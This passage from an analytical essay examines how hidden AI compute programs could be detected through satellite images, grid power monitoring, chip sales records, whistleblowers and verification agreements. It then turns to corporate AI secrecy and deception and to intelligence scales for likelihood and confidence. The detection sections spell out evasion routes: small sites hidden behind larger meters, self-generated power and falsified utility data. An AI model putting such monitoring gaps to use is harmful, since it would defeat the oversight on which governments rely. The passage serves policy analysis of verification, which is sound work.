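| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite one test of a program that searches satellite images for data centers. The program found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to show that small sites are undetectable, and the test provides little evidence about deliberately disguised sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They also acknowledge that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones.

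Analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, and its computing capacity from its power. Epoch AI does this by counting cooling units and their fans in satellite images, 404 Media reported. The estimate doesn't show what the chips are doing. The site's roof could look the same whether the chips were serving chatbot users, forecasting the weather or training a forbidden model.

Electricity records can reveal a site that images miss, unless the site generates its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. It notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a determined government might power a site of that size without using the public grid.

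#### Chip purchases

Sales records offer another way to look for hidden clusters, because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips untraced, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't always reveal where they are. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covered only 15% of the chips, although it was not meant to include smaller sites.

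Smuggling can make sales records very misleading. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, so more than half of the central estimate is an allowance for undocumented smuggling.

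US prosecutors accuse Yih-Shyan Liaw, a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). Ilie (2026), in *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia*, relays another outlet's report that China's spy agency has run a secret campaign to help Chinese companies obtain advanced chips. If that second-hand account is right, the Chinese state is helping buyers hide from investigators.

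The smuggling mainly shows that a buyer can hide the purchase of hundreds of thousands of chips, which lowers *d* for any search that relies on sales records. It is not good evidence of a secret government AI program, because Chinese companies would want smuggled chips for ordinary products as long as US export controls kept them from buying enough legally.

An agreement between governments could raise analysts' confidence again. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China jointly control new chips and open their data centers to each other's auditors. The group estimates that with this cooperation, which doesn't yet exist, the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a program using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

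#### Many small sites

A government or company could also split training among many small sites that exchange their results from time to time. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated how hard it would be to find such a network in the United States. A site with 16 H100s would use about 26 kW, roughly as much as 20 households, and would run day and night. It would stand out on its own electricity meter because most businesses use far less power at night, so the operator would have to hide it behind the meter of a larger business.

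Parshall considers a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the size at which California's law on frontier AI starts to apply. The run would need about 131 of these sites working for two years, hidden among some 235,000 businesses that use enough electricity to mask one. Random inspections of about 2,650 of those businesses a year would reach 2.3% of them in two years. Any one site would have a 97.7% chance of escaping inspection, but the chance that all 131 escaped would be about 5%.

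The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

- Inspectors always recognize a hidden site when they visit it. If they recognized only half, they would need about twice as many visits.
- The operator needs 131 sites. A run one-tenth the size would need only 13, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year.
- Sites hide in businesses that use at least five times as much power as the site. If the operator could put small sites inside much larger businesses, the numbers would rise to about 6,700 visits a year for the larger run and 40,000 for the smaller one. The US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.
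- The electricity data are honest, and the sites don't generate their own power.

Some practical evidence supports the method. Cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at 4,000 sites, by Parshall's estimate, each using 20 to 40 kW. The power company compared the electricity entering local lines with the amount its meters recorded, and eventually cut the annual theft by more than 80%. Unlike the growers, a foreign government could alter the power company's data, so Parshall's figures apply to private groups inside a cooperating country and not to a rival state's own program.

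#### People and publications

Splitting a program into small sites hides the buildings but involves more people. If each of 130 site hosts has an independent 1% chance of reporting the program in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 73%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly argues that whistleblower programs could still work when the clusters are small. A state that screens and threatens its hosts could push the 1% much lower, and fear would probably affect all of them at once.

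Hiring can also reveal a secret program. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and describes tracking many of the leading researchers as feasible. If 50 well-known specialists left their jobs and stopped attending conferences, an intelligence service would probably notice. The paper acknowledges that a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary hardware might go unnoticed.

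A halt in publication can be evidence of a secret program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and rightly concluded that the work had become secret. The inference was sound because fission had been an active field and scientists normally published. If there was an 80% chance that they would stop publishing with a secret program and a 5% chance without one, their silence would have raised the estimated probability of a program from 30% to 87%.

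That reasoning would be harder to apply to AI now. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published detailed information on GPT-3's design and training in 2020, and calls for a return to that openness. Companies now often withhold such details to protect their products, so a team may stop publishing only because it has found something it can sell.

#### Finding it in time

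A secret program may achieve its purpose before inspectors find it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries, either of which might secretly resume work at full speed. In Gan's main example, the agreement stays worthwhile only while each country has at least 6.9 months to respond to cheating. A country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later, because its computing power keeps growing. The time available to respond therefore becomes too short after about 19 months.

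Parshall's inspectors have two years to find a site. To have the same 95% chance of finding it within seven months, they would need to make visits at a rate of about 9,100 a year. Gan's timings come from an illustrative scenario with assumed costs and benefits, so the exact months matter little. They differ so much from the AI Futures Project's decade mainly because Gan's cheating country resumes at full speed, while the AI Futures Project's hidden program has only a small fraction of the world's chips. An assessor who says that monitoring would catch a hidden program "in time" should therefore specify the size of the program and the amount of time.

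### Secrecy and deception in AI companies

The most common hidden AI system is a company's next model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its public announcement on April 7, 2026, which means by February 24 at the latest. Anyone who assessed AI in March from released models alone was therefore describing the previous generation.

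An assessor should assume that a leading developer has a stronger model than its public one unless there is evidence otherwise. This assumption has better support than Kuiken's similar one about China, because developers routinely use new models internally for weeks or months before release and often reveal the timing later. An assessor can record the gap between internal use and release for each model and revise the assumption if the gaps shrink. A company's silence is not evidence either way, because the company would usually say nothing whether or not it had an unfinished product.

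Laws can make a lack of reported incidents stronger evidence that none occurred. Maheshwari and colleagues explain that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require developers to report on the risks of internal use. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company had a serious incident last year. If outsiders would learn of such an incident 30% of the time, hearing of none lowers the chance that one occurred to 15%. If reporting duties and whistleblower protections meant outsiders would learn of an incident 80% of the time, hearing of none would lower it to 5%.

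That improvement applies only to people who would see the reports. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that companies submit their indicators of insider threats confidentially, mainly to regulators. A regulator who receives no reports may therefore learn something from their absence, but the public learns much less from seeing none.

Keeping a model, a training method or a customer list private is ordinary commercial secrecy when the company has a business reason and doesn't claim to have disclosed everything. Such secrecy can still leave assessors badly informed. It becomes what intelligence analysts call denial when the company hides something from people who are trying to check it, for example by moving a risky project to a subsidiary just before an audit.

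Calling something "deception" requires evidence that the company knowingly created a false impression. A false statement isn't enough, because the company may have been mistaken. An early denial from OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, for example, would have been deceptive only if someone at OpenAI already knew that its agents were responsible. Good proof would be a dated message or log that contradicted the company's later statements, or records that staff altered after an investigator asked for them.

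Selective publication is harder to classify, because every published paper may be accurate. A company that publishes four favorable safety studies and withholds six unfavorable ones has misled its readers if it presents the four as its complete results. If it never said how many studies it ran, an outsider who knows only that some are missing can fairly call the record selective. An internal instruction to withhold the six because they contradicted the company's public claims would justify calling it deceptive.

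One borderline case is from April 2025, when Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it differed from the model the public could download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. But Meta's announcement had labeled the version as experimental, so a careful reader could discover the difference. On that evidence, it seems fair to call the entry misleading. Submitting the tuned version under the public model's name would have been strong evidence of deception.

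Assessors can often distinguish concealment from deception more easily by asking a precise question, such as "Are your staff using any model that is more capable than the ones you have released?" A company that declines to answer has kept a secret. If it answers "no" and a dated record later shows that its management knew otherwise, the assessor has evidence of deception. California's law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a direct answer on that subject deserves somewhat more weight than a slogan on the company's website.

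## Stating likelihood and confidence

An assessor who searches for a hidden AI program, finds nothing and estimates a 23% chance that one exists must then convey that estimate to readers. Intelligence agencies usually express likelihood in words such as "unlikely", and many add a level of confidence to describe how well founded the estimate is, but readers often misunderstand both.

### The American and British scales

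ODNI's ICD 203 gives analysts two sets of terms for the same seven bands of probability. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which the UK government says Defence Intelligence developed in the early 2000s. The current version is in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for the UK's analysts.

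| ICD 203, first set | ICD 203, second set | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
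| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one set of terms. A product that mixes sets must include a note that the paired terms mean the same thing.

Adjacent American bands share an endpoint, so 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British bands have gaps of about five points, covering 30 of the 100 points in total. The 23% estimate for the hidden program falls into one of these gaps, and an analyst would presumably round it up to "unlikely", but an estimate of 52% has no obvious term. The gaps may help analysts avoid arguing over whether something is 79% or 81% likely, which few of them could know.

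The two countries can also describe the same estimate differently. A 42% chance is "unlikely" in the US but a "realistic possibility" in the UK, which sounds more alarming.

Neither scale works well for very small risks. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 0.1%. The lowest American band starts at 1%, so the scale has no term for that estimate. The British term "remote chance" would cover both 0.1% and 4%, a risk 40 times as large.

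The American scale is adapted from one in Sherman Kent's "Words of Estimative Probability". Kent had helped write a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He meant a chance of about 65%, but found that colleagues who had agreed to the wording had meant anything from 20% to 80%. In response, he drew up a table with five bands, in which "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. He called analysts who wanted such definitions "mathematicians" and those who resisted them "poets".

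In *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a former analyst proposes replacing the seven probability bands of ICD 203 with four broad ones. The analyst reports that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the ICD 203 scale, and argues that nobody can forecast human behavior to within five percentage points. But experiments cited in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) suggest that forecasters can usefully distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability. Four bands might still be better if analysts would use them but ignore a seven-band scale.

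### How readers interpret the words

A scale helps only if readers know it. Wintle and colleagues showed 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from published US intelligence reports. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers meant. The researchers then measured how much each participant's range overlapped with the ICD 203 band for that term. For example, if someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, their range would share 10 percentage points with the official 5–20%. The two ranges together span 19 points, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

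| Where readers could find the official range | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official band |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table, one click away | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half the people who could open the table or the pop-up said they had done so or were recorded doing so. The table that many agencies put at the front of a report therefore probably does little for most readers. Writing "likely (55–80%)" each time is clumsier but works much better.

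Agencies could also change the ranges to match how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built scales this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and people understood them better than the official ones. But no set of ranges can match every reader's usage when readers disagree about what "unlikely" means.

Phrases that convey the same probability can also lead to different decisions. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was said to have "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though other participants had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words conveyed an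 implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. Since ICD 203 forbids analysts from shaping a judgment to favor a policy, this finding is a good reason to prefer numbers.

Specific numbers are also easier to calculate with. Mandel, Tran and colleagues, in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, found that people calculated more accurately with single probabilities than with words, but that ranges such as 0.70 to 0.80 gave no advantage over words. Suppose an AI attack requires two independent steps, each 65% likely to succeed. The chance that both succeed is 42%. A reader who knows only that each step is "likely (55–80%)" can conclude only that the chance that both succeed is between 30% and 64%, a range that runs from "unlikely" to "likely".

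PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgments don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% can look too precise. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments with 481 and 624 participants. The 41 intelligence analysts who took part were split about equally between preferring words and preferring numbers, while most of the other participants preferred numbers. Most people in both groups found numbers more informative.

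### The 1976 trial of percentages

In an experiment that began in January 1976, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts put a percentage beside selected judgments, along with an A, B or C for high, medium or low confidence in the source material. The experiment followed complaints from senior Pentagon officials about phrases such as "hostilities possibly will". Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, traces the idea to two generals who thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could too.

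The agency then asked 750 readers what they thought, and 128 replied. Most of those who replied liked the percentages but showed little enthusiasm for the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and began giving percentages for all major judgments in one of its main series of reports. It kept doing so until at least August 1977, and probably for about two more years.

Marchio found no definitive explanation for why the practice ended. A main cause was probably the loss of its backers, including Robert Ellsworth, the deputy defense secretary, who left in January 1977. Many readers had also never asked for numbers. A study that year, drawing on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence, found that people were mostly satisfied with words such as "probably", even though they knew readers interpreted such words differently. Some analysts worried that percentages suggested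 more precision than the evidence justified. One analyst also blamed poor training and the agency's failure to track which judgments proved accurate.

The survey measured only whether readers liked the percentages, and 83% of those asked didn't reply, so it doesn't show that percentages made intelligence worse. A Canadian intelligence unit had more success between 2004 and 2011, when it added numbers to its verbal estimates, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, its staff resisted at first but got used to the numbers, and using them made staff pay more attention to their judgments.

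### What does "high confidence" mean?

In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, analysts said with "high confidence" that the country was continuing its weapons programs. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, point out that this could have meant that the claim was 90% likely to be true, or that it was only about 60% likely but most analysts agreed it was probably correct.

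To prevent this confusion, ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is likely" breaks the rule. Analysts should write that an attack is likely, then give their level of confidence in that judgment, and the reasons for it, in a separate sentence.

The rule separates likelihood and confidence on the page but doesn't explain how they differ. ICD 203 allows analysts to base confidence on their logic, the quantity and quality of their sources, and their understanding of the topic, but it doesn't define "high", "moderate" or "low". Under the National Intelligence Council's own definitions, which Marchio reproduces, high confidence generally means that the information is high-quality or that the issue allows a solid judgment. Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly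 corroborated, or that there are serious concerns about the sources.

British analysts choose a confidence level after rating the information, the rigor of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. PHIA also has them write a statement, probably more useful than the level itself, that explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

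A National Intelligence University paper released by ODNI in 2024 found that US agencies all put most weight on the quality of sources when setting confidence levels, but only some also considered assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Most products seemed to default to "moderate" confidence, so readers learned very little from the label. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in a 2017 judgment about Russia, while the NSA had only moderate confidence. Readers couldn't tell from the labels alone whether the NSA thought the judgment was less likely to be true or thought the evidence was weaker.

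The paper sets out four options for agencies: reinforce the levels with clearer common guidance, refine the concept, replace it, or do nothing. Its authors suspect that the concept is at fault, in which case clearer guidance wouldn't be enough.

Their example shows why the concept is hard to define. They think an analyst could plausibly write that the imaginary country of Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia and have moderate confidence in that judgment. But they call it nonsensical to write that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade and to have low confidence. Kelly and colleagues, who studied how people read the Admiralty grades, make a similar argument with numbers. An estimate of 99% can be at most one percentage point too low, and they think so little room for error is inconsistent with low confidence.

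The estimate could still be much too high, but this is unlikely. If 99% is the average of all the figures the analyst considers possible, there is at most a 2% chance that the right figure is 50% or lower. So if low confidence means that the right figure could be almost anything, an analyst can't have low confidence in an estimate of 99%.

But the combination makes sense if confidence means how much evidence the analyst has about the particular case. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a doctor who tells a patient that she almost certainly doesn't have a rare disease, because so few people have it. The estimate may be excellent even though the doctor has run no tests.

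In 2007, the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President George W. Bush on a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden was sure that it was part of a weapons program ("Of course it is") but reported low confidence because analysts couldn't find the program's other parts. Bush decided that low confidence couldn't justify a preemptive strike. Hayden's wording is consistent with the laws of probability, although it would be nonsensical by the National Intelligence University paper's reasoning.

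Readers tend to confuse likelihood with confidence even when analysts don't. A higher level of confidence should narrow the range around an estimate, but in Irwin and Mandel's experiments it mostly changed the estimate itself, among analysts as well as the public. A reader who sees "likely" and "high confidence" might therefore assume 75% when the analyst meant 65% with high confidence. In *Probability and confidence*, Duke (2023) found that numerical ranges helped readers understand probability words but not confidence levels. Stating the source of the uncertainty did help in an experiment with 510 people.

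### Splitting confidence into three parts

Friedman and Zeckhauser would replace the single level with answers to three questions:

- **Reliability of the evidence:** how far does the estimate depend on evidence about this case, as opposed to the analyst's prior assumptions?
- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how widely could sensible analysts differ about the right figure?
- **Responsiveness to new information:** how much might the estimate change with further study in the time available?

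Suppose two teams each estimate a 60% chance that criminals could use a new AI model for serious hacking. One team thinks the figure could reasonably be anywhere from 55% to 65%, and the other anywhere from 30% to 85%. Extra safeguards would cost $5 million and prevent a $10 million loss if the danger is real, so they are worth buying if the probability is above 50%.

If the company must decide today, buying the safeguards has an expected benefit of $6 million, or $1 million after costs, with either range. The ranges matter if the company can first run a week of tests that would move each estimate to one end of its range. With the narrow range, the company would buy the safeguards whatever the result, so the tests are worth nothing to it. With the wide range, the estimate has a 45% chance of falling to 30%, in which case the company would not buy the safeguards, and a 55% chance of rising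 to 85%, in which case they would be worth $3.5 million after costs. The tests would raise the expected gain from $1 million to about $1.9 million, so the company should pay up to $0.9 million for them.

A wide range of probability estimates is a reason to delay a decision only if the delay will narrow the range. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA team searching for him put the chance that he was in the compound at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. President Obama had asked for more intelligence the previous fall. By spring the agencies had run out of practical ways to get it, and further delay risked letting the target escape. The reactor at al-Kibar, by contrast, was years from producing material for a weapon, so Bush had time to wait for more information.

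Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials would use these distinctions. In 2016 they gave 223 students at the National War College, mostly mid-career military officers and civilian officials, three hypothetical decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. They randomly varied the probability and each of the three parts of confidence. All four factors affected the students' answers, though the effect of reliable evidence on support for acting narrowly missed statistical significance.

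Responsiveness, or how much analysts expected further study to change their assessment, had its largest effect on whether officials wanted to gather more information. But even when analysts expected little change, officials were more willing to wait if the analysts disagreed with each other (an average of 5.0 on a seven-point scale) than if they agreed (4.3). Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this sensible, but it is hard to see what officials would gain by waiting unless they doubted that little would change.

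In another experiment, 1,000 members of the public made political forecasts and rated the three parts separately on five-point scales. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and 25% of the time the ratings differed by at least three points. A single label would have hidden those differences. Neither experiment tested whether the ratings led to better decisions. Three ratings for every judgment would soon tire readers, so analysts might report only the parts that matter to the decision.

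### Rewriting a vague sentence

AI risk reports often contain sentences like this one:

> AI could soon help criminals carry out devastating cyberattacks.

"Could" fits any probability above zero, and nobody can check "soon" or "devastating". A version with a likelihood, a confidence level, its basis and what would change it might read as follows, with invented figures:

> It is likely (about 65%) that by the end of 2028 a criminal group will use an AI agent to shut down a hospital's computers for at least a day, with the agent carrying out most steps of the attack. Confidence in this estimate is low because it depends mainly on tests against simulated networks without active defenders, and the specialists consulted gave figures from 35% to 85%. Repeated success in tests against defended networks would raise the estimate to about 80%, and repeated failure would lower it to about 45%.

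The new version commits the authors to an event and a date, so others can later check how accurate such forecasts are. It also lets readers check that the figures are consistent. If success would raise the estimate to 80% and failure would lower it to 45%, then an estimate of 65% implies a 57% chance of success. Authors who think success is almost certain should already give a higher estimate.

### The case against a single probability

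Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that a probability is often the wrong way to describe AI risk. Probability suits randomness, such as the roll of a die whose sides are all known, but most of the uncertainty about a catastrophe that has never happened comes from ignorance.

Lohn imagines a six-sided die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. One side certainly has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, or 17%, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6, or 67%. The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents ignorance about the unseen sides. Someone who wanted a single probability might answer 33%, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

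Experts who know very different amounts can therefore give the same probability. Lohn calculates probability by dividing the evidence for an outcome by the total evidence for and against it. An expert whose evidence is 25% for a catastrophe and 75% against gets a probability of 25%. So does an expert whose evidence is 0.1% for and 0.3% against, with the remaining 99.6% assigned to ignorance.

This might explain part of the disagreement about AI. In the study where the skeptics estimated 0.1%, a more concerned group estimated 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could put the evidence for a catastrophe at just 0.05%, if the skeptics put the evidence against it at 49.95% and the concerned group put it at only 0.15%. They would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe. The study didn't include the questions needed to find out, and Lohn thinks the groups probably also differed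 about the evidence for one.

Despite these objections, Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. Those questions are useful, but it is hard to turn the answers into numbers. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each assessment is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming.

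Belief and Plausibility also aren't always enough to make a decision. Suppose a bet costs $40 and pays $100 if the die shows a star. The bet is worth taking only if the probability of a star is above 40%, which lies between the Belief of 17% and the Plausibility of 67%. Someone using Lohn's estimate of 33% would refuse. Someone who gave each unseen side an even chance of being a star would get 42% and accept. The choice depends on an assumption about the unseen sides, even if no one states a probability.

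At a stake of $10, though, the bet is worth taking even if none of the unseen sides has a star, and at $80 it isn't worth taking even if they all do. Policymakers can apply the same test to a safeguard against an AI catastrophe. They don't need a single probability if the safeguard is worth adopting at both ends of the probability range. If it is worth adopting only at the upper end, they need a best estimate and an explanation of how much of it is guesswork.

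## Publishing conclusions when the evidence cannot be shown

Readers need to see the evidence behind an estimate to check it properly. Intelligence agencies often can't publish their evidence because, for example, quoting an intercepted call would show an adversary which phone is being monitored. Instead, they sometimes release declassified key judgments, a few pages of conclusions from a much longer secret document.

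In January 2017, for example, US intelligence agencies published a public version of their assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. ODNI's *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017) gives their conclusions, levels of confidence, a disagreement between agencies and a note explaining the terms. A notice on every page states that the conclusions are identical to those in the classified version but that the full supporting information is not included.

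### Iraq: the missing caveats

The CIA published a white paper on Iraq's weapons on October 4, 2002, three days after the National Intelligence Council finished its secret estimate. The key judgments in the two documents were almost identical in layout, but the wording differed in ways that mattered:

| Secret estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|
| "We judge that" all key aspects of Iraq's biological weapons program are active. | All key aspects are active. |
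| Iraq probably has between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agents, although "we have little specific information". | Iraq probably has a few hundred tons. |
| The Energy Department thinks that the aluminum tubes Iraq is buying are probably not for its nuclear program. | "Some" specialists think that the tubes are probably for conventional weapons. |
| Air Force intelligence disagrees that Iraq is developing drones mainly for chemical or biological attacks. | Most analysts believe that a drone is probably for biological attacks. |

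The white paper also raised the possibility of a biological attack on the US homeland. In the estimate, analysts had expected Iraq to attempt one only if the regime feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge.

The official in charge told Senate investigators that he had avoided "we" for reasons of style, because he didn't know which agency would appear as the author. Without "we judge", the judgments read as facts. The council had a better reason for not publishing disputes between agencies. If Iraq learned that American experts believed the tubes were for rockets, it could use that as a cover story. But the white paper mentioned conventional weapons anyway, which gave Iraq the cover story. American readers still didn't learn that the doubters included the government's own nuclear experts. The National Security Archive (2004), a research group, described the Senate's finding as the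 CIA "misleading the public".

### Iran: the first sentence

The council tried to avoid a repeat with its 2007 estimate on Iran. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, describes the estimate as a 140-page document with 1,500 source notes, an annex of alternative hypotheses and a box defining terms such as "likely" and "high confidence". The key judgments kept their caveats when published, but most readers didn't get past the opening high-confidence statement that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program".

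A footnote defined "program" as weapon design and secret uranium work, excluding the enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian. That enrichment was the main target of international sanctions and would determine how soon Iran could build a bomb. Treverton could not find the second point anywhere in the key judgments. The next judgment, that Iran was at least keeping open the option of developing nuclear weapons, got little attention. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran's nuclear ambitions on hold, U.S. agencies conclude* explained that obtaining weapons-grade material was the main obstacle, but the headline did not convey this. Iran's president called the estimate a "great victory".

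The agency heads had approved the text on November 27 as a secret document for officials who knew the subject. They put the halt first because it was the biggest change from earlier estimates, and analysts are supposed to point out such changes under ICD 203. President Bush decided to publish the key judgments that weekend, partly because he expected them to leak. His national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, felt he couldn't rewrite them because Congress would compare the two versions and accuse the administration of manipulation. Hadley thought the drafters would have written them "very differently" for the public. But the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that Congress had already asked for an unclassified summary, so the drafters had some reason to expect publication.

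In *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, Phillips (2008) complained that the release left out the evidence, so nobody outside government knew what had prompted the change. But senior officials were still repeating the judgment in early 2012, and new information tended to confirm it.

### Russia: two levels of confidence

In the 2017 assessment, the CIA, FBI and NSA agreed that Vladimir Putin had "aspired to help" Donald Trump's election chances. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in this judgment and the NSA had moderate confidence, but the published text gave no reason for the difference.

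Eight years later, the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) explained that the judgment had depended mainly on one highly classified CIA report. The assessment's note on language associated high confidence with good information from multiple sources, so the reviewers thought the NSA's "moderate" confidence was closer to the standards. They also found that the drafters had left out credible reports suggesting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won.

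The public sourcing note had mentioned "multiple corroborating sources" and the behavior of pro-Kremlin politicians and media, but not how important a single report was to this judgment. Disclosing that might have endangered the source, so the agencies may have been right to leave it out. Readers also could not have known that the agency heads had excluded the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau from the work.

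The reviewers found the overall assessment "defensible" and praised its sourcing. The Japan Times reported that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, didn't mention this support when he presented their work. Instead he wrote that Obama-era officials had "manipulated intelligence". DiResta (2025), in *Retconning 'Russiagate'*, accused him of encouraging people to rewrite history.

Ratcliffe's opponents also quoted the review selectively. House Intelligence Committee Democrats said it confirmed that the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified allegations about Trump and Russia, had played no role in the assessment's conclusions. The assessment's secret version did include a disclaimer saying so, but its main text cited a summary of the dossier in support of the "aspired" judgment, and the reviewers thought this undermined the judgment's credibility.

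Like the assessment it criticizes, the review relies on evidence the public cannot see. One CIA officer said of a key clause in the secret report that "five people read it five ways". The reviewers checked the raw intelligence and decided that the drafters' reading fit it best, but the public cannot verify this.

### COVID-19: a divided verdict

In August 2021, the US agencies agreed that two explanations for the pandemic were plausible: natural exposure to an infected animal and a laboratory accident. They disagreed about which was more likely. ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* gave the split:

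| Position | Agencies | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Natural exposure more likely | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Low |
| Laboratory accident more likely | One agency | Moderate |
| Undecided | Three agencies | None given |

A reader can't settle the question by counting how many groups favored each explanation, because the five that favored natural exposure may have relied on the same evidence. The summary attributed the disagreement largely to differences in how agencies weighed intelligence reports, scientific publications and the gaps in both.

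Two months later, the government released a fuller text (ODNI, 2021). ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021) sets out the arguments for each explanation and why confidence was low. For example, several researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had reportedly fallen ill in autumn 2019 with symptoms consistent with COVID-19. Analysts didn't consider this diagnostic of the pandemic's origin, since even a confirmed hospital admission wouldn't show which disease a patient had. This version was much more useful to outsiders because they could check many of its arguments against published science.

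In January 2025 the CIA, previously undecided, announced that it now thought a research-related origin of COVID-19 more likely than a natural one. HealthDay's *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, but Confidence Remains Low* (2025) quotes the agency's statement, which included "with low confidence" near the start of the sentence and added that both explanations remained plausible. The CIA had reviewed existing evidence and had no new intelligence. Despite the statement's careful wording, the Daily Mail's headline was "CIA now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab", which the fact-checking site Science Feedback rated misleading. The Associated Press did better with *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (Klepper, 2025), whose full headline also mentioned the agency's low confidence in its finding.

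### What readers can learn from key judgments

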